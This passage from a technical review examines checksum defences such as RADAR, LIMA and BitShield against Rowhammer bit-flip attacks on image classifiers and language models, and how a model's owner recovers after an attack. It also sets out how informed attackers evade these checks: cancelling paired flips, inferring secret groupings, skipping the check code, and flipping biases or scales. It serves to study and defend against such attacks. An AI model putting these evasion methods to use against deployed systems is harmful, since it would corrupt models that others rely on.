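                i = k + N*t                      # original position
                if i < length(loaded_weights):   # skip padding
                    loaded_weights[i] = 0
```

The list `bad` is an addition to the published method. It keeps a group at zero even if a later flip cancels the first one and the group passes its next check. It needs one bit per group, or 2.8 KB for ResNet-18 with groups of 512, and belongs in protected memory with the signatures.

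The list would still be needed if the zeros were written back to DRAM. An all-zero group has the signature 00, which usually differs from its reference signature. If an attacker then flips the MSB of one of its weights, the sum becomes 128 or −128 and the signature becomes 01 or 11. If the new signature matches the reference, the group passes the check with a weight of −128 in it.

LIMA checks between inferences, so it has to write the zeros to DRAM. Its rule still works on a zeroed group. The top and bottom bits of a zero sum match, so the group passes later checks. If an MSB then flips, the sum becomes 10000000, which fails.

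### Why zero is a good replacement

Most weights are close to zero. In the 8-bit ResNet-18 that *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* examined, 99.66% of the weights had a magnitude below 32, on a scale that runs to 128. Flipping the MSB of a weight of 10 changes it to −118, which is 128 steps from its correct value. Setting the corrupted weight to zero leaves an error of 10 steps, which to a first approximation reduces the effect on the network's loss by 92%.

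Zeroing a group also erases its other weights, and these errors add up. If the weights of ResNet-18 follow a bell curve, the 99.66% figure implies a typical size of about 11 steps. Erasing roughly 140 such weights causes as much total squared error as one MSB flip, and erasing 512 causes nearly four times as much. Zeroing still helps because the attacker chose the flipped weight for its large effect on the loss, while the others mostly have small effects, some of which cancel out. Smaller groups lose less because they contain fewer correct weights.

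Engineers zeroed weights to repair random memory errors before anyone used the method against attacks. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (2017) calls it weight nulling. On CIFAR-10, a network with weight nulling kept 95% of its original accuracy at a bit error rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.002% without it.

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* reports that replacing a weight with the average of its neighbours worked less well than setting it to zero. Hosseini and colleagues considered using the group's sum to guess which bit had flipped, but warned that a wrong guess could do further harm.

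The sizes of the weights might be a better guide to which weight was flipped. Only about 0.02% of ResNet-18's weights have a magnitude of 64 or more, so a group of 512 has about a 90% chance of containing none. An MSB flip would make a small weight large enough to stand out in such a group, and the program could flip the bit back. But an attacker could instead target a large weight, turning 100 into −28, which looks normal. Neither the RADAR nor the LIMA paper tests this approach.

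### Accuracy after zeroing

Li and colleagues measured accuracy after attacks of five and ten bit flips. ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 90.15% to 40.72% after five flips and to 18.01% after ten. ResNet-18's fell from 69.79% to 5.66% after five and to 0.18% after ten. The table shows the accuracy after zeroing the flagged groups.

| Network | Group size G | 5 flips, not interleaved | 5 flips, interleaved | 10 flips, not interleaved | 10 flips, interleaved |
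|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 82.66% | 85.64% | 80.86% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 16 | 76.39% | 83.72% | 70.53% | 77.96% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 68.06% | 73.35% | 61.62% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 66.60% | 67.51% | 62.69% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 256 | 65.12% | 66.15% | 59.95% | 64.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 62.89% | 62.87% | 57.46% | 60.69% |

Zeroing makes a useless network usable again, but it doesn't restore the original accuracy. With interleaving, it raises ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to 66.33% for groups of 128 and to 60.69% for groups of 512. The RADAR abstract says accuracy recovers to above 69% after ten flips, but no result in the paper supports this.

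Interleaving improved recovery in ten of the twelve comparisons and made it slightly worse in the other two, by 0.30 and 0.02 points, though Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Interleaving improves detection and spreads the erased weights across the layer instead of removing much of a single filter. But it separates flips that would otherwise share a group, so RADAR may have to erase more groups.

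Hosseini and colleagues report that zeroing restored ResNet-18's accuracy to as much as 68.96% with LIMA's groups of 7 to 9 weights. Before the attack, its accuracy was 69.12% with LIMA embedded and 69.22% without. They give only this best recovery figure, so the average may be lower. LIMA can use such small groups because it needs no separate storage. With groups of 8, RADAR's signatures for ResNet-18 would take about 357 KB instead of 5.6 KB.

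### What causes the remaining loss

Ten bit flips can make RADAR flag at most ten groups, so with groups of 8 weights it zeroes at most 80 of ResNet-20's 268,000 weights, or 0.03%. The network's accuracy after recovery is still 9 percentage points below that of the clean network.

Random damage has a much smaller effect. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* describes a test that flipped 0.1% of the bits in ResNet-18 at random and set every weight that failed a parity check to zero. This erased about 93,000 weights and lowered accuracy by 4.35 points. RADAR, with groups of 512, erased at most 5,120 weights in the same type of network, and accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Part of the 4.35-point loss probably came from about 80 weights in which the MSB and one other bit both flipped, which parity doesn't detect, so erasing random weights alone would lower accuracy by less than 4.35 points.

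One reason for the difference is that attackers pick weights the network depends on. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Three chosen flips reduced its success rate on simulated tasks from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips left it at 80%. Restoring such weights matters more than restoring average ones, and zeroing removes them without restoring their original values.

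Attacked weights are also larger than average. Among the flips that Li and colleagues sorted by weight size on ResNet-18, 4.4% hit weights outside the range from −32 to 32, while only 0.34% of all weights in the other ResNet-18 were outside that range. The search therefore picked large weights about 13 times as often as random selection would, although most of its targets were small.

The effect of zeroing a group also depends on the size of the attacked layer. A group of 512 weights is 5% of ResNet-18's first layer but 0.02% of its largest layers. Flips often concentrate in a few layers, so zeroing may remove a substantial part of a small layer.

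Missed flips are the other likely cause, because their damage stays in the network. RADAR misses about one flip in 20 on ResNet-18. Recovery might succeed almost completely after most attacks and fail after a few, but we can't tell from the average, and Li and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between attacks.

The harm from a missed flip depends on when the search chose it. In one attack that Liu and colleagues ran on VGG-16, their NeuroPots defence repaired only six of ten flips, including the first three, but accuracy returned to 91.34%, about the same as before the attack. Progressive bit search chooses each later flip for a network that the earlier ones have damaged, so the later flips may do little once the earlier ones are repaired. LIMA mostly misses late flips, which may help explain its good result.

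The published results can't separate the two causes. A simple test would be to zero the same groups in an unattacked network, where any loss would come from the erased weights alone.

### Repeated attacks

Zeroing lets an attacker erase a whole group with a single flip. On ResNet-20 with interleaved groups of 32, recovery left accuracy 17 points below normal after five flips and 29 points below after ten. With groups of 8, the losses were 5 and 9 points. An attacker can therefore keep lowering the network's accuracy by flipping more bits, even if RADAR detects every flip.

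Small layers are the easiest for an attacker to erase. ResNet-18's first layer has only 19 groups of 512 weights, so 19 detected flips, one in each group, would zero the whole layer and ruin the network. The attacker would not need the mask key, because any 19 consecutive weights fall into 19 different groups if the stride equals the number of groups.

Rowhammer makes this harder because the layer occupies only three or four memory pages, and the attack by Yao and colleagues allowed one flip per page. Using groups of 64 in this layer would also raise the number of flips needed from 19 to 147.

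A defender should limit how many groups the system may zero in each layer. Attacking a copy of the network and measuring its accuracy would show where to set the limit. Beyond that limit, the system should stop answering or reload its weights. It should also record every alarm, because a partly zeroed network gives more wrong answers with no outward sign of a fault.

### Corrupted reference signatures

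If a defender keeps the reference signatures in DRAM instead of on the chip, an attacker can make RADAR zero an intact group of weights by flipping either of the group's two signature bits, without searching for sensitive weights. The signatures for ResNet-18's first layer occupy only 38 bits.

A corrupted reference can also hide an attack. An MSB flip always changes the group's S_B bit, and about half the time it changes nothing else. In those cases, also flipping the stored S_B would make the damaged group pass the check.

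A defender who has to keep signatures in DRAM can store a cryptographic hash of the whole signature table on the chip and check the table against it each time the table loads. This adds little work for ResNet-18, whose table is about 2,000 times smaller than its weights. If the table fails the check, the program should reload it before zeroing any weights.

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) suggests either keeping checksums in secure memory or refreshing them periodically. Refreshing them is safe only if the program recomputes them from a clean copy of the weights, because recomputing them from weights in DRAM could make an attacker's changes part of the new reference.

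### Halting and reloading

A system can also stop answering until it has clean weights. This avoids wrong answers, but it lets an attacker shut down the service with a single detectable flip. Li and colleagues mention using a secondary system to keep working in the meantime.

*NAPER* describes such a system for devices like surveillance cameras. It runs two networks of the same design with different weights, averages their outputs and stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If a layer in one network fails, the system can use the other network alone while it recovers the damaged weights by subtraction. With a time limit of 200 milliseconds per output, this reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, compared with about 75% for one unprotected network. The system needs three sets of numbers in memory, and recovery fails if errors hit the same layer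 in two of them.

Reloading the whole model removes every flip, including those the check missed, and may be quick enough to weaken the case for zeroing. ResNet-18 occupies 11.7 MB, and one inference took about 3.3 seconds in Li and colleagues' simulation, so local storage that delivers 3.6 MB per second could replace all the weights in the time of one inference. Downloading them over a connection of one megabit per second would take about a minute and a half, in which an attacker could make roughly 19 more flips at the pace Yao and colleagues achieved.

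Hosseini and colleagues suggest reloading only the flagged groups. For ten groups of 512 weights, that is 5 KB of data. Reloading restores those groups exactly, but any flips in unflagged groups remain.

Interleaving can cancel much of this saving. If the stride equals the number of groups, each of the 512 weights in a group from ResNet-18's largest layers lies in a different 4-kilobyte block of the file, so reading the group's blocks means reading nearly 90% of the layer. A defender can avoid this by storing the backup in group order, but should then encrypt the backup, because its order reveals the grouping.

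The program also has to read the clean copy directly from storage. Operating systems keep recently used files in DRAM, so an ordinary read may return the page that the attacker has just corrupted. Placing the new weights elsewhere in memory also helps, because weak cells stay in the same positions and the attacker would have to line up the targets with weak cells again.

### Restoring from a protected backup

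A protected backup can restore weights almost immediately, but a full copy takes as much space as the model itself. NeuroPots makes the backup smaller by steering the attacker toward a small set of decoy weights.

NeuroPots, by Liu and colleagues, chooses a few neurons at random and multiplies their outputs by a factor such as 2 or 3. In the version that needs no retraining, it divides the weights leading out of these neurons by the same factor. The network's calculations stay almost the same, but the gradients of these weights grow. Progressive bit search looks for large gradients, so it tends to pick these weights, which serve as decoys. NeuroPots checks the sum of the decoy weights in each filter, and if the sum has changed, it copies the original weights back from a trusted execution environment.

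The NeuroPots evaluation used 50 progressive bit search attacks on each of six networks. NeuroPots detected every attack and brought accuracy to within 3 points of the original network's in 84% to 98% of cases, depending on the network. When the attacker could flip only one bit per page, the range was 78% to 92%. On ResNet-20, NeuroPots brought accuracy within 3 points in 96% of unrestricted attacks, while RADAR's average accuracy after five flips was still 4.5 points below normal.

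The backup for ResNet-34 takes up 99 KB, or 0.5% of the model, and checking and repair add 0.69 ms to an inference of 13.45 ms. The decoys have two further costs that zeroing avoids:

- **Lower accuracy without an attack.** ResNet-34 fell from 72.56% to 71.05% with the version that needs no retraining.
- **Easier attacks.** ResNet-20 collapsed after an average of 4 flips with decoys, compared with 13 without them.

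A backup could instead cover weights that are already sensitive. In a robot-control model related to the one above, Gao and colleagues protected one layer, which held 3.1% of the weights, and let the attacker search the rest. The robot still completed 60% of its simulated tasks after 100 bit flips. Backing up 3.1% of a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take about 217 MB, which is too much for the on-chip memory of most accelerators.

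Embedded codes such as the one by Rahaman and colleagues restore damaged bits without a backup. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) and *BitFlipScope* (2025) describe repair methods for language models.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Delay | Extra storage | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the flagged groups | Almost none | None beyond the check | 3 to 9 points lower on ResNet-18 after ten flips, with interleaving |
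| Halt | Until someone supplies clean weights | None | No answers in the meantime |
| Reload the flagged groups | Time to read a few kilobytes or more | Clean copy in storage | Original, except for missed flips |
| Reload the whole model | Time to read every weight | Clean copy in storage | Original |
| Restore decoys from a protected backup | 0.07 to 0.87 ms per inference, including the check | 0.1% to 1.3% of the model | Usually within 3 points of the original |

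Reloading the whole model is best when the system can wait for it, as most servers can. The check then only has to detect the attack, not locate the flipped weights, so the defender can use larger groups. If the model is large or storage is slow, it makes sense to reload only the flagged groups at first and the whole model later, to remove any flips the check missed.

Halting suits systems in which a wrong answer is worse than none, such as a program that screens medical scans for a doctor who can read them unaided. For systems that must keep running, such as a moving car, Hosseini and colleagues recommend zeroing the flagged groups as temporary damage control. The car can zero the groups immediately and keep driving while the weights reload in the background. The smallest groups whose checksums fit in protected memory will preserve the most accuracy until the reload finishes.

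A protected backup is more useful for a device that needs high accuracy immediately and can't fetch a clean copy quickly. With a backup, the owner has to accept slightly lower accuracy all the time and trust that attackers will target the decoys. A device with neither a backup nor a reachable clean copy can use zeroing alone, but only until it reaches its limit on zeroed groups.

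## What an attacker who knows the scheme can do

Most of the tests so far used attackers who ignored the checksum. An informed attacker can try to flip bits so that the changes cancel in a group's sum, avoid the bits the signature covers, work out the secret grouping, or disable the check. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who lacks RADAR's secrets, while Hosseini and colleagues tested attackers who know LIMA's exact groups.

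### Flips that cancel

Li and colleagues simulated an attack on ResNet-20 in which the attacker tries to pair MSB flips so that their effects cancel in a group's sum. The attacker made the ten flips chosen by progressive bit search and ten more meant to cancel them.

Without interleaving, the detection rate dropped sharply and zeroing restored much less accuracy, but interleaving kept detection close to the rate for an ordinary ten-flip attack. The attacker has to guess which weights share a group, and interleaving makes the obvious guess wrong. If the two flips of a pair land in different groups, the check detects both.

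This test kept the grouping secret. If the grouping leaked but the mask did not, each pair of flips would cancel with probability 1/2. An attack with ten pairs in ten different groups would then escape detection entirely about once in 1,024 attempts, but on average half of its 20 flips would go undetected. The mask alone would therefore usually be enough to detect the attack, but too many flips would be missed for zeroing to repair the network.

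This calculation assumes a fresh mask bit for every weight. If RADAR's 16-bit key repeats instead, weights 16 places apart share a sign, and an attacker who knows the grouping could predict some cancelling pairs without the key. A defender can prevent this by generating the mask with a cipher. Each check of ResNet-18 would then need 11.7 million mask bits, or about 1.5 MB of cipher output.

### Avoiding the MSB

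An attacker can also flip b6 instead of the MSBs, but this needs about 30 flips rather than 10 on ResNet-20. RADAR includes an optional third signature bit to counter this attack.

Even the two-bit signature would almost certainly detect such an attack. It catches about half of all lone b6 flips, so 30 of them in different groups would all go undetected only about once in a billion attacks. But about 15 of the flips would stay in the network after zeroing, so the third bit matters mainly to a defender who relies on zeroing.

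In Hosseini and colleagues' test on ResNet-18, an attacker who flipped neither b7 nor b6 needed more than 200 flips instead of about 14. LIMA still detected every attack, because some of the low-order flips caused a carry into the top two bits of a group's sum.

### LIMA's tests with known groups

Hosseini and colleagues gave the attacker LIMA's exact grouping and tested three ways around the check:

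- **Low bits only.** The attacker avoids the top two bits of every weight.
- **Opposite flips.** The attacker pairs each flip with one in the same bit position of another weight in the group, so that the sum stays the same.
- **Matching flips.** The attacker pairs each flip in a top bit with one in the corresponding low-order bit of another weight, so that the top and bottom of the sum still match.

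Matching flips work only because LIMA keeps its reference in the weights, so they wouldn't help against RADAR.

The tests allowed either one or two flips per 4-kilobyte memory page. An attack succeeded if it reduced ResNet-18 to random guessing (0.1% accuracy on ImageNet). It failed if it reached 1,200 flips or could find no more usable bits. Without LIMA, an attack needed 22.6 flips on average when limited to one per page and 14.2 when limited to two.

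| Method | Group size | One flip per page | Two flips per page | Increase in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bits only | Small | Failed | 250.2 flips, detected | 17.6 times |
| Low bits only | Large | Failed | 215.2 flips, detected | 15.2 times |
| Opposite flips | Small | Failed | Failed | |
| Opposite flips | Large | Failed | 251.5 flips, undetected | 17.7 times |
| Matching flips | Small | Failed | Failed | |
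| Matching flips | Large | Failed | 104.5 flips, undetected | 7.4 times |

The attacker both ruined the network and avoided detection in only two cases, each with large groups and two flips per page. Hosseini and colleagues recommend smaller groups to counter this attack.

Even the failed attempts badly damaged ResNet-18, which started at 69% accuracy. Those with low bits cut its accuracy to about 0.39% and those with matching flips to about 0.5%, making it useless in both cases. Only the failed attempts with opposite flips left it partly working, at 22.69%. Matching flips are also designed to pass the check, so LIMA would probably not have raised an alarm.

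Much of the protection at one flip per page comes from the page limit rather than from LIMA. Hosseini and colleagues grouped neighbouring weights, so nearly every group lies within a single page, and flipping two of its weights would break the limit. Interleaving spreads each group over many pages, which allows two flips in the same group without breaking the limit. This hinders an attacker who has to guess the groups, but makes it easier for one who knows them to flip pairs that cancel. RADAR therefore depends heavily on keeping its stride secret.

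The same experiments confirm that a check has to cover every layer. Hosseini and colleagues also attacked an earlier watermark scheme that protects only one or two layers. Attackers who avoided those layers always succeeded and needed at most 3% more flips than on an unprotected network.

### Whether the page limit still holds

An attacker can flip only one chosen bit per page because weak memory cells are scarce. Flipping two particular bits would require a piece of physical memory with weak cells in both positions, each able to flip in the right direction.

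*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) estimates the chance of finding such a place in 128 MB of memory, assuming 34 weak cells per page. The estimate is almost 1 for one chosen bit, 0.03 for two and 0.00003 for three. The true chance for two bits is about four times lower, because the formula counts cells that flip in either direction.

The odds vary greatly between memory modules. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 40 DDR4 modules in which hammering flipped between 0.11 and 2,065 bits per million. The table applies those rates to an attacker who has mapped the weak cells in 1 GB of memory, and assumes that weak cells are scattered at random.

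| Module | Flips per million bits | Chance of placing one chosen bit | Chance of placing two on the same page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least vulnerable | 0.11 | 3% | 3 in a billion |
| Median | 33 | 99.98% | 0.03% |
| Most vulnerable | 2,065 | Almost 100% | 67% |

One chosen flip per page is therefore a fair assumption for a typical module but not for the worst ones. These odds are for a particular pair of bits. An attacker who can use any of several hundred pairs has a much better chance, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold.

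The limit applies only to chosen flips, and hammering often flips other weak cells on the same page. Tol and colleagues reduced these accidental flips to about four per page by using a gentler hammering pattern. In the desktop tests by Abumandour and colleagues, pages filled with target data received roughly three to five flips each.

Accidental flips make a checksum harder to evade, because an attacker who carefully cancels two flips may still set off the alarm with an accidental third. A flip in a random bit of an 8-bit weight has about a 25% chance of changing RADAR's two-bit signature, and four such flips in different groups would raise an alarm 68% of the time. LIMA also reacts to flips in the lowest two bits, so it would catch a single random flip about 62% of the time and at least one of four about 98% of the time.

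Graphics memory has fewer weak cells, but attacks on it have improved quickly. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found eight flips across four memory banks of one Nvidia A6000. Hu, Brown and colleagues used better hammering patterns in *GDDRHammer* and produced an average of 129 flips per bank, or about 2,000 per gigabyte. That is only about one flip per 130 four-kilobyte pages, so an attacker would rarely find two useful weak cells on the same page.

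But an attacker on a GPU can flip bits outside the weights instead. Hu and colleagues flipped a bit in a page table, which records where each program's data lies in memory. This gave an ordinary GPU program read and write access to all of the GPU's and host processor's memory. The Hacker News (2026) describes another attack, GPUBreach, that also corrupts GPU page tables and gives the attacker full control of the host.

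An attacker with this access can overwrite any number of weights, so a limit on flips per page no longer matters. The attacker can also read any secrets kept in DRAM. A checksum therefore needs the same isolation from the operating system that it needs against GPUThor.

### How many groupings an attacker has to try

Hosseini and colleagues count W − 1 possible strides and G possible starting points for LIMA in a layer of W weights with groups of G. The table compares these counts with those for RADAR's mask key and a keyed permutation in a layer of 36,864 weights.

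| Secret | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| RADAR's mask key | 2¹⁶ |
| LIMA's stride and starting point, G = 144 | About 2²² (5.3 million) |
| A permutation generated from a 128-bit key | Up to 2¹²⁸ |

An attacker can test guesses at LIMA's grouping on a computer because LIMA's reference is in the weights. Only about a quarter of the groups pass under a wrong grouping, so checking 20 groups rules out almost every wrong guess. An ordinary computer could try all 5.3 million possibilities in seconds.

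Hosseini and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker has all the weights, which is enough to run this search, even though they call it "highly unlikely" that an attacker would know the exact groups. A defender should therefore treat the results for known groups as the normal case for LIMA.

A keyed permutation like SANAI's would prevent such a search, but it would also scatter each group over many filters. LIMA computes a group's sum with the layer's own multiplications, and each output of a layer adds up weights from only one filter. A defender would therefore have to shuffle weights only within each filter or sum the groups in some other way.

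Against RADAR, the attacker has to flip bits in the running system instead and watch for signs of an alarm, such as a change in the network's answers after weights are zeroed. This is slow and visible, but the 16-bit key offers less protection than its 65,536 possible values suggest. Each result could show whether two weights have the same mask sign, so an attacker who knew the grouping might need only about 15 results to work out every sign that matters. A defender should therefore change the key after every alarm, before the attacker can combine several results.

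The stride is secret only if the defender chooses it privately. If a system copies the published rule from Li and colleagues' experiments, the attacker only has to guess G. RADAR could use a keyed permutation more easily than LIMA because it already computes its sums in a separate step, though it would still have to fetch scattered weights.

### Checksums and cryptographic codes

Secrecy matters so much because the effect of a bit flip on a checksum is easy to predict. An attacker who knows the groups and the mask can calculate which flips cancel each other, and the check will miss them every time.

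A message authentication code (MAC) combines data with a secret key in a way that hides this relationship. Even an attacker who knows the grouping and everything else except the key has only about one chance in 2ⁿ of making a change that passes an n-bit code, whether the change affects one bit or thousands.

Some protection can remain even if the key leaks. HMAC-SHA-256 is a MAC built on a cryptographic hash. If its codes are in protected memory, an attacker with the key still has to search for a change to the weights that leaves the code the same. This takes about 2ⁿ attempts for an n-bit code, or about 18 billion billion for 64 bits. Many of the changes found this way would also need bit flips that the memory chip can't produce.

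These guarantees depend on the MAC's length. A MAC cut to two bits would miss a quarter of lone MSB flips, whereas RADAR's two-bit signature catches all of them. RADAR's signature works well for the flips attackers usually make, while a long MAC also detects unusual ones.

A 64-bit MAC for each layer would take very little protected memory, but computing it would be slow. In Guo and colleagues' GPU tests, SHA-256 took longer than inference itself. A defender could run the grouped checksum at every inference and the MAC less often. Flips that cancel in the checksum would then go undetected only until the next MAC check.

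### Changing the keys regularly

A defender can also make a leaked secret less useful by replacing it. Re-keying RADAR means choosing a new mask and grouping, then computing new reference signatures. Computing the signatures is quick; in Li and colleagues' simulation, a full check of ResNet-18 took about 0.06 seconds.

New groups help more than a new mask. If two MSB flips cancel in one group, a new random mask exposes them with probability 1/2. A new random grouping usually separates them, and the check then catches both. In a layer with 72 groups, changing the grouping and the mask together would leave the pair hidden with probability about 1/144. After re-keying, the check may also catch b6 flips that it missed before.

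The new signatures must be computed from clean weights, so the defender should first verify the weights with a MAC or read a clean copy from storage. The defender could instead compute several sets of signatures before deployment, each with its own key and grouping, and rotate through them. Eight sets for ResNet-18 would need about 45 KB of protected memory.

LIMA is harder to re-key because its reference is part of the weights. The owner has to embed a new check in a clean copy of the model, which took 15 to 150 seconds per network in Hosseini and colleagues' tests, and then replace the weights in memory. Re-keying also does little to protect LIMA as long as the grouping comes from a simple stride, because an attacker who can read the new weights can search for the new grouping.

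How often to re-key depends on how fast the attacker can act. Yao and colleagues needed about five seconds per flip once they had prepared the memory. Changing the key daily would leave time for a complete attack with a stolen key, whereas changing it every few seconds would force the attacker to keep stealing new keys. Re-keying can't stop an attacker with permanent access to the protected memory.

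### Flips outside the checked weights

An informed attacker may choose numbers that the checksum doesn't cover. RADAR and LIMA check 8-bit weights, but many classifiers also store biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, as 32-bit integers. Flipping a high-order bit of a bias can change the integer by billions and push a whole channel of the layer's output to its limit for every image.

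Abumandour and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack called CoarseHammer. The attack can use a flip in any bit of these numbers, so the attacker needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights. In their tests on a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, a single random flip in the 32-bit values lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a random flip in the 8-bit weights.

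They also ran the attack on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory, steering the target data onto 16 vulnerable pages. The median accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 95.9% to 9.3%, and that of ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. Abumandour and colleagues didn't run the attack against RADAR, but a checksum over the 8-bit weights would not detect flips in the biases.

Protecting the biases takes little memory or time because there are few of them. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18 has about 5,800 output channels, so one 32-bit bias for each takes up about 23 KB. A defender with that much protected on-chip memory can store the biases there. Otherwise, the defender can check all the biases with a MAC, which needs only a few bytes and very little time.

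### Attacks on the checking code

A checksum also fails if the program never compares it with the reference. RADAR and LIMA both run this comparison in software, and Li and colleagues don't discuss flips in the code that runs RADAR.

Flips in code are a particular danger for compiled models, because a deep-learning compiler can turn a neural network into a standalone program that contains both its weights and the instructions for running it. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) showed how a single flip could disable a checksum in such a program. In its example, the flip turns an ordinary instruction into one that leaves the current function early, so the program never reaches the checksum comparison.

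They then flipped every bit of the code in 13 compiled classifiers, one at a time. Each program had between 11,588 and 45,369 bits, any one of which could reduce the classifier to random guessing when flipped. These bits made up 2.9% of the code on average. The three programs that stored their weights as 8-bit integers were still vulnerable, with between 11,588 and 15,846 such bits each.

Adding a checksum of the code doesn't solve the problem by itself, since an attacker can skip that comparison as well. BitShield, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, instead makes a calculation depend on the code checksum:

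1. During compilation, BitShield adds a guard that measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the network's answer into a random guess. Before deployment, the owner records the normal range of this value on the training data.
2. The compiler scrambles some of the numbers the guard needs, using a checksum of the correct code as the key.
3. At each inference, the program computes the checksum of the code in memory and uses it to unscramble those numbers.
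4. If the code has changed, the numbers come out wrong. The guard's result then usually falls outside the normal range, which raises an alarm.

Skipping the unscrambling step also gives the guard wrong numbers. The compiler spreads the scrambling over many instructions, so an attacker would need many precise flips to remove it. BitShield also compares ordinary checksums before each layer and stops the program quickly on a mismatch, unless the attacker has disabled these checks.

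Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten programs with full-precision weights, against simulated Rowhammer attackers who knew exactly how it worked. An attack counted as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without triggering an alarm or a crash.

| Target | Attacks | Stopped | Average accuracy after a successful attack, without BitShield | With BitShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5,000 | 100% | 12.69% or 80.37%, depending on the attacker's aim | No attack succeeded |
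| Weights | 2,500 | 92.52% | 10.95% | 54.10% |

BitShield stopped 97.51% of all attacks and added an average of 2.47% to inference time. The highest overhead was 8.22%, on ResNet-50 for ImageNet, because the guard does more work when the last layer is large.

BitShield's perfect result against code attacks includes the 47% in which the attacker found no usable bit to flip, so there was no attack to detect at run time. The guard and the ordinary comparisons each stopped about 25%, and the remaining 3% did too little damage to succeed. Attackers who targeted the weights raised their success rate to 15.29% by avoiding up to 90% of the bits with the most influence on the guard.

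RADAR could borrow BitShield's main idea by scrambling values that a layer needs and using a checksum of RADAR's own code to recover them. Skipping or altering the check would then disrupt inference instead of leaving a corrupted network running normally. BitShield's code checksum, Adler-32, is a public formula without a key, so a keyed checksum would be safer against deliberate changes. A chip designer can protect the check more directly by keeping its code in on-chip read-only memory or building it as a fixed circuit.

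## Language models and other number formats

Li et al. and Hosseini et al. tested their checksums on image classifiers with 8-bit weights. Language models can have thousands of times as many weights, often store them in other formats, and depend heavily on a few of their internal signals. These differences affect which bits a check must cover, how long the check takes, and whether zeroing is safe.

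### Which bits recent attacks flip

In language models with 8-bit integer weights, the most significant bit (MSB) is still a main target. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that flips only the MSBs of 8-bit weights and is designed to make a model's answers wrong while keeping its text fluent. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 50 simulated flips cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o's rating of the text's naturalness fell only from 66 to 63 out of 100.

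*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, such as naming Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. The attack took four bit flips in an 8-bit Qwen3-8B, which still scored 81% on GSM8K afterwards. All the flips in the main tests were in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible word. Without access to that layer, the attack still succeeded with 17 flips elsewhere, so checking only the output layer isn't enough.

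CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues, needs no knowledge of the parameters. In language models, it targets attention biases and normalisation weights (which rescale the signal between layers) instead of the main weights. These targets hold less than 0.04% of the parameter bits. With up to 64 flips, the attack reduced each of four language models to guessing in at least 81.5% of runs.

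| Attack | Values attacked | Flips | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentStriker | 8-bit integer weights | 50 | MSB |
| SilentStriker | 4-bit floating-point weights | 100 | The one that changes the weight most |
| TFL | 8-bit integer weights | 4 to 13 | Those that keep the weight in the layer's normal range |
| TFL | 16-bit floating-point weights | 3 to 14 | Those that keep the weight in the layer's normal range |
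| CoarseHammer | Normalisation weights and attention biases | Median of 24 on the most resistant language model | Any |

RADAR would almost certainly detect SilentStriker's MSB flips but not CoarseHammer's flips, which lie outside the main weights. The values that CoarseHammer targets in Llama-3.2-3B occupy about 227 memory pages, or less than 1 MB, so a defender can protect them the same way as a classifier's biases.

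The step sizes of quantized weights, also called scales, need protection too, because many weights share each scale. *Rotated Robustness* cites an attack that corrupts a whole group of weights by changing its scale. If each group of 32 four-bit weights shares a 16-bit scale, the scales take up an eighth as much memory as the weights. In a large model, the scales are too big to keep on the chip, so the checksum has to cover them.

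### Why a single flip can ruin a language model

Each weight in a layer multiplies one component of the layer's input, called an input channel. In language models, a few channels carry much larger values than the rest, which magnifies any error in the weights that multiply them. *Rotated Robustness* reports one case in which a single MSB flip on the most active of a layer's 3,584 channels raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.13 to 428,000.

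RADAR always detects a single MSB flip, but an attacker who knows the grouping and mask key can hide it with one more flip in the same group. *Rotated Robustness* tested this attack on three language models, and the damage was almost the same as without RADAR. On ResNet-18, by comparison, attackers who knew LIMA's groups needed at least seven times as many flips as usual to ruin the network undetected, so keeping the grouping secret matters even more for language models.

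Interleaving can also be counterproductive when it groups weights from the same input channel. PyTorch stores the weights for one output side by side, so in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, weights on the same input channel are 4,096 places apart. With groups of 512, this layer has 32,768 groups. If the stride equals the number of groups, it is a multiple of 4,096, and all 512 weights in a group belong to the same channel.

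Each channel's weights then fall into only eight groups. If ten MSB flips hit random weights on one channel, RADAR would miss about 23% of them, compared with about 0.01% if the ten flips hit random weights across the layer.

Reordering the layer with an odd stride avoids this, because 512 successive steps then reach 512 different channels. Grouping neighbouring weights also puts a channel's weights in different groups, but it may put TFL's flips in the same group, since they probably cluster in the rows for the words the attacker wants to promote. A keyed permutation protects against both patterns.

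### Floating-point weights

Many language models use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For ordinary weights, the value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

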